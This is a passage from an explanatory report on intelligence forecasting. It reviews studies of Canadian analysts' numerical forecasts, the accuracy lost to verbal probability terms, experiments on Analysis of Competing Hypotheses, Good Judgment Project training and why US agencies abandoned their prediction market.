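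Stastny and Lehner infer that readers learned from the reports' analysis even when they rejected its conclusion. In 37 cases, readers moved their forecasts away from the one the report implied, and 32 of those changes improved accuracy. One reader started at 60%, took the report to imply 75%, and then dropped to 25%. But about four in five of the events never happened, so almost any downward revision was likely to improve accuracy.

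### Canadian forecasts with numbers attached

Scorers don't need to impute probabilities if analysts record the ones they mean. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 15 analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. Mandel explains in the Canadian magazine *Policy Options* that Barnes ran the division and had given its probability terms fixed numerical values, such as 1 in 10 for "very unlikely". The numbers appeared in internal drafts but not in the reports sent to policymakers.

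The researchers reviewed 3,881 judgments made between March 2005 and December 2011. They kept only unconditional forecasts with a numerical probability and a clear outcome, and after a few other exclusions, 1,514 remained. Two experts from outside the division determined what had happened.

The average Brier score was 0.074 on the 0-to-1 scale, and 94% of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. Calibration was also good, with an index of 0.016 (zero is perfect), compared with 0.097 for the US reports and 0.047 for the ICPM. The main fault was underconfidence, as events that the analysts called likely happened more often than they had forecast. They were even more cautious on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers.

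Underconfidence is fairly easy to correct. As GJP had done, the researchers extremized the forecasts, moving them closer to 0 or 100 percent. Using an exponent of 2.2 cut the typical gap between forecast and frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. But they had chosen the exponent to fit these same forecasts, and they warned other agencies not to copy it without first studying those agencies' own forecasting records.

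The exclusions might have made the analysts look more accurate than they were, since about a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to have a clear outcome. Giving those outcomes partial or intermediate values raised the Brier score only to 0.090. In a similar check, assigning a 50% probability to forecasts without numbers raised it to 0.097.

These scores can't show that Canadian analysts were better than American ones, or that writing down numbers made them accurate. The Canadians were scored on predictions they had chosen to make, including some safe ones, such as that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months. The Americans were scored on questions that Stastny and Lehner wrote and found particularly hard. The Canadian study also scored what the analysts meant, whereas the American one scored what readers understood. Canadian policymakers received only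 the words, and may have disagreed about their meaning as much as the American readers did.

The study does show that an agency can track the accuracy of the forecasts in its ordinary work. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), which reviews about a decade of the Canadian research, reports that few agencies do so.

### How much accuracy do words lose?

Even if every reader understood "likely" in the same way, the word would not distinguish a 57% forecast from a 78% one. Friedman and colleagues measured how much this affects accuracy, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 GJP participants made on 380 questions. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its verbal category, which is 67.5% for "likely" on the directive's scale, and scored it again.

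They also tried coarser systems. Low, moderate and high confidence divide the scale into three parts if readers treat them as probabilities, as they often seem to. Phrases such as "we assess" divide it into only two, because they imply little more than that something is probably true. The table shows how much worse the Brier scores became, on average and at the median question.

| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
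|---|---|---|
| The directive's seven ranges | 0.7%; median 0.9% | 6.1%; median 1.7% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9%; median 1.2% | 40.4%; median 10.2% |
| Three confidence levels | 11.8%; median 7.3% | 236.1%; median 54.7% |
| Two ("we assess") | 31.4%; median 22.1% | 562.0%; median 141.7% |

Superforecasters' errors grow by such large percentages partly because they were so small to begin with. If a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it does not happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding to only two categories changes the forecast to 25% and raises the score to 0.0625, which is 156 times as large but still good. Rounding to the directive's scale changes the forecast to 3%, and the score barely changes. The directive's scale does much better than seven equal ranges because its categories at the extremes are narrow.

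Most analysts, then, would lose little accuracy by using the official scale if readers interpreted it as intended. Vaguer language reduces accuracy far more, and most of all for the best forecasters. These figures probably understate the loss in practice, because Friedman and colleagues assumed that every reader would convert a phrase into the same number, while Stastny and Lehner's readers gave widely different numbers for the same phrase.

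GJP's volunteers were not intelligence analysts and made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the results may not carry over to analysts or to forecasts several years ahead. The ability to make fine distinctions did not seem to depend on mathematical skill, since education and numeracy made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for overall accuracy. Forecasters whom GJP had randomly assigned to teams or to a short training course could make finer distinctions than the others, so Kent's "poets" could probably learn to use numbers as well.

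Some analysts have another reason to avoid numerical probabilities. They told Lehner and Stastny informally that readers tend to mistake them for the results of a formal statistical analysis. The Canadian division avoided this problem by keeping its numbers internal.

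## Do structured techniques or probability training improve accuracy?

Researchers have tested ACH on working intelligence analysts and found no gain in accuracy. GJP's probability training, which took less than an hour, made volunteers' forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate, but nobody has shown the same gain for analysts doing their jobs. The agencies have kept the structured techniques and closed the prediction market.

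### An experiment with 50 analysts

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested ACH on 50 British analysts in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. The analysts had an average of 14 months' experience and had signed up for the same training course. A randomly chosen half took the ACH lessons and then used the method's eight steps on a problem. The other half worked on the problem before their lessons, using any approach they liked.

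The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a detainee came from. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common twelve characteristics were in each tribe, and which of those characteristics the detainee had. The Conda, for example, made up 30% of the population, and 90% of them were under 40. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, combining the tribes' sizes with the evidence gives probabilities of 46% for Conda, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda. Someone who weighed all twelve characteristics correctly but ignored the tribes' sizes would put Acanda first, at 36%.

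| Average result | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Error, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between the analyst's ranking of the tribes and the correct one | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. ACH helped analysts recognise which characteristics were informative, but did not make their probabilities more accurate. Mandel and colleagues suspect that ACH's scoring rule is the reason, because it requires analysts to ignore all the evidence for a hypothesis after carefully rating every item.

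The researchers also write that the analysts without ACH "performed better", which is more than their data can support. The confidence interval for the difference in error runs from 2 points lower with ACH to 11 points higher. A 10% improvement, roughly what GJP's training achieved, would have been about 2 points here, so the experiment does not quite rule out a benefit of that size.

Defenders of ACH can also object that real cases are messier. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no compelling reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should help with a hard one. But ACH is also meant to help analysts think of new hypotheses and consider deception, and their problem required neither. It supplied all the hypotheses and told the analysts to assume that a truth serum had made the detainee honest. The experiment is therefore good evidence about ACH as a way of combining evidence,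 but weaker evidence about its other uses.

Earlier experiments, which Artner and colleagues reviewed for RAND, gave mixed results. In a study published in 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. In a 2004 MITRE experiment, ACH reduced confirmation bias only among people without a professional intelligence background.

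### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Both groups gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. When the same analysts judged only whether the detainee came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two probabilities added up to about 100%. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect, in which people tend to give a possibility a higher total probability when they judge its parts separately.

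A simple calculation can correct this error after the analyst has finished. If someone gives the tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, and subtracting 5 points from each brings it to 100%. Corrections of this kind cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts then cut it to 9, a total reduction of 61%. Averaging groups of only three analysts gave most of the benefit of averaging.

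The 61% figure is less impressive than it sounds. Giving each tribe 25% would have produced an error of about 13 points, which is smaller than the typical analyst's error even after the correction. Averaging pulls answers towards 25%, and Mandel and colleagues found that it reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount. However, it also brought the analysts' ranking of the tribes closer to the correct one, which it did not do for random answers, so the analysts' judgments did contain useful information.

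### Overcorrection and noise

In *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (2018), Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock argue that SATs treat biases as if they ran in only one direction. An analyst who hears many warnings about overconfidence and none about underconfidence may overcorrect. The Canadian analysts whose forecasts Mandel and Barnes scored were already too cautious, so warnings about overconfidence would probably have made their forecasts worse.

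They also argue that SATs neglect noise, meaning random variation between analysts or in one analyst's judgments from day to day. Breaking a problem into a matrix replaces one judgment with dozens, each of which can vary. An example adapted from Mandel and colleagues shows how this can change the answer. In the version of ACH that they tested, analysts mark evidence against a hypothesis as −1 (inconsistent) or −2 (highly inconsistent). Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three items count more strongly against hypothesis B, and differ only on how inconsistent evidence must be to get a −2. All three give A a total of −5. An analyst who uses −2 freely gives B −6 and favours A, one who hardly ever uses it gives B −3 and favours B, and one in between gives B −5, a tie. (The paper states the first two results the wrong way round.)

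### How the agencies use structured techniques

Artner and colleagues read 63 intelligence reports from 2013 and 2014 for their pilot review. Only 18 openly used an SAT. Ten of those used alternative scenarios, and none openly used ACH, although some analysts may have used it without mentioning it. ACH, the technique researchers have studied most, may therefore not be the one that matters most in practice.

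The reviewers found that reports with SATs covered a wider range of outcomes, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue. This is partly true by definition, since a report built around several scenarios has to discuss several outcomes. The reviewers also knew which reports used SATs when they judged them, and they did not check whether any forecasts had come true.

### GJP's training experiments

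GJP tested its training on a much larger scale. In the tournament's first year, it randomly assigned its poll participants to probability training, scenario training or no training (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Each course took about 45 minutes.

The probability course taught people to start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. For example, one question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would stop being Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. A trained forecaster might first look up how often Italian prime ministers lose office in a period of that length, then adjust for the news. The course also covered averaging several estimates, extending past trends with care, and common errors such as overconfidence.

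The scenario course taught people to imagine more possible futures, question their assumptions and make sure their probabilities added up. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that GJP designed it to be very similar to the training intelligence analysts already received. The first-year experiment is therefore the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two approaches. Probability training beat scenario training, which beat no training, and both differences were statistically significant.

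The table shows average Brier scores, on the 0-to-2 scale, for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question's life.

| First-year forecasters | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone, but shown others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| In teams | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Probability training improved these scores by about 9% to 13%, and putting untrained people in teams improved theirs by about 18%. In the second year, training improved the mid-question scores from 0.39 to 0.36 for people working alone and from 0.32 to 0.28 for teams. In the first week of a question, however, trained teams scored slightly worse than untrained ones, at 0.40 against 0.38.

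Chang and colleagues put the gain over all four years at 6% to 11%, but they could not say which parts of the course produced it. From the second year, GJP merged the scenario material into the probability course, and in the third year it added advice on politics, such as learning who holds power and what they want. The later results are therefore for a course that included some of what analysts already learn, and only the first year's results separate the two kinds of training.

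The course participants were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate education. They chose their own questions, and GJP showed them their scores and ranked the best performers on leaderboards. Analysts might gain less from the course because they have already had months of training, or more because they rarely learn how accurate they are. Samotin and colleagues report that GJP's course circulated as training material for analysts, but they did not measure its effect. The closest evidence is an earlier experiment by Mandel, in which tree diagrams helped analysts solve artificial probability problems.

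### The case for structured techniques

Supporters of SATs also defend them on grounds other than accuracy. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that the techniques force analysts to spell out their reasoning and examine other explanations. A colleague can then find the weak assumption, which is hard to do when the analyst gives only a probability, such as 70%. Artner and colleagues compare analysts to football scouts, whose job is to help the coach beat the other team, not to predict who will win. Analysts also explain past events and warn of dangers that may never happen.

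These benefits would be valuable, but whether SATs deliver them also needs to be tested. Artner and colleagues found that most of the scenario reports in one of their samples did not explain how the scenarios were developed, so using a technique does not guarantee that readers can follow the reasoning. An experiment could give readers reports produced with and without an SAT and compare how many planted errors they find in each.

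Researchers could also test whether SATs improve warnings. Artner and colleagues suggest reviewing past major events, such as coups, to see whether SATs had helped analysts anticipate them. Such a study would also need to include periods without these events, because a technique that led analysts to predict a coup every month would appear accurate if researchers examined only the months with coups.

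Heuer was not keen on such tests. In a 2010 email to the International Association for Intelligence Education, he asked whether common sense was not enough to show that ACH generally improves analysis. He added that he would be inclined to ignore any experiment that did not reproduce exactly how the agencies use the method. Mandel and colleagues have often met a similar attitude among people who teach SATs, who feel there is nothing to lose by using them. But SATs take time, and almost everyone the RAND researchers interviewed said that many analysts find them too slow, especially for reports with short deadlines.

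### Why the agencies gave up the market

The ICPM produced scores for ten years, but no agency adopted it permanently. Samotin and colleagues recount that the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the agencies, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was not a research agency's job, and the funding ran out in 2020. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited the market. None of the officials knew of any attempt to use GJP-style polls in finished reports.

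To find out why, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals in 2021 and 2022.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Lack of interest among decision-makers | 56% |
| Doubts about the forecasts' accuracy, or ignorance of it | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

These figures are less reliable than they appear. The researchers mainly asked how to make sure new forecasting projects outlast the research stage, then sorted the answers by the obstacle each implied. They also found most interviewees through earlier forecasting projects or their own academic contacts, so people who had never heard of the ICPM were not interviewed.

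"Bureaucratic politics" covers several problems. No office had the job of getting analysts to use the forecasts, and analysts gained nothing professionally by citing them. The market also gave junior and senior analysts' opinions equal standing. One interviewee thought middle managers would fear a system that recorded "where they were inaccurate".

Artner and colleagues warn that accuracy reviews can reward easy calls and penalise analysts who take on hard ones, which is a reasonable fear if managers use the scores badly. GJP reduced this problem by comparing each forecaster with others on the same question, so an easy question gave nobody an advantage. An agency could also use the scores to correct its forecasts rather than to rank its staff.

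### Are scorable questions too narrow?

A different objection is that accurate probabilities don't help policymakers much. In interviews with Samotin and colleagues, one official said that forecasting tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful", and another argued that important decisions seldom depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%.

The difference between a 20% and a 40% probability sometimes changes a decision. Suppose rerouting ships around a strait costs $10 million, and a blockade would cost $30 million if the ships were caught in it. Rerouting makes sense if the chance of a blockade is above one in three, so it is justified at 40% but not at 20%. If a blockade would cost $500 million, rerouting makes sense at either probability, and the extra precision doesn't affect the decision. The objection that such precision doesn't matter is therefore right about some decisions,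 and the only way to tell which is to compare the costs.

The complaint about narrow questions is harder to answer. A policymaker may want to know whether a country is becoming unstable, and a question precise enough to score may not capture that. The CIA article *Limits of Prediction* adds that analysts do well when they extend current trends, but are reduced to "throwing darts" when they forecast a break from the norm. If so, a good average score might come mostly from questions on which nothing changed.

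The interviewees suggested taking questions from the National Security Council's requests, letting analysts write some of the questions, and mixing general questions with specific ones. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method from RAND and Metaculus, starts from a broad question and identifies the forces that could shape the answer. Those that are important and uncertain are the best subjects for forecasting questions. For an unstable country, the questions might be whether the army gets paid, whether food prices double and whether the governing coalition splits.

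This makes the questions more relevant, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give an unpaid army as evidence about the country's stability, and a score can't settle that. Tournaments can test the parts of an argument more easily than the argument as a whole.

### Combining the two approaches

In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (RAND, May 2026), Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro propose that agencies use forecasting to support scenario planning, red-team analysis and other established SATs without replacing them. In the made-up border crisis, for instance, a team could use ACH to list the possible explanations and the signs that would distinguish them. It could then ask several analysts for the probability that troops will cross the border by a given date, average the answers and score them later.

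Some evidence supports each half of the proposal to combine SATs with averaging and probability training. SATs seem to widen the range of outcomes that analysts discuss, while averaging and training make probability estimates more accurate. The proposal also fits the agencies' habits, which may make them more likely to adopt it. But the combination is untested, and the unpacking effect is a reason for caution, because listing more hypotheses can inflate their total probability unless someone corrects it.

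Other reformers want to make forecasting part of the agencies' routine. Perry World House (2022), a University of Pennsylvania research centre, recommended explicit percentages, a platform run from a central office such as that of the Director of National Intelligence, and polls instead of a market. Sixty percent of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees would require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents feared that analysts would treat this as a box to tick, and Artner and colleagues warn that the same can happen with SATs. In December 2024, the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* was still urging the Director's office to set up crowd forecasting across the agencies.

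IARPA has since turned to software that helps analysts reason. Its REASON program, which began in 2023, aims to point analysts to evidence they have missed and find gaps in their arguments, according to *LLMs to Fill the Void*, an article on AI in intelligence forecasting. SATs have much the same goals.

Public crowd forecasting for the US government has declined. RAND took over an existing platform in 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative, hoping to inform government policy. It attracted 3,433 forecasters and about 200,000 forecasts, but RAND has closed it and kept only an archive of the questions and scores.
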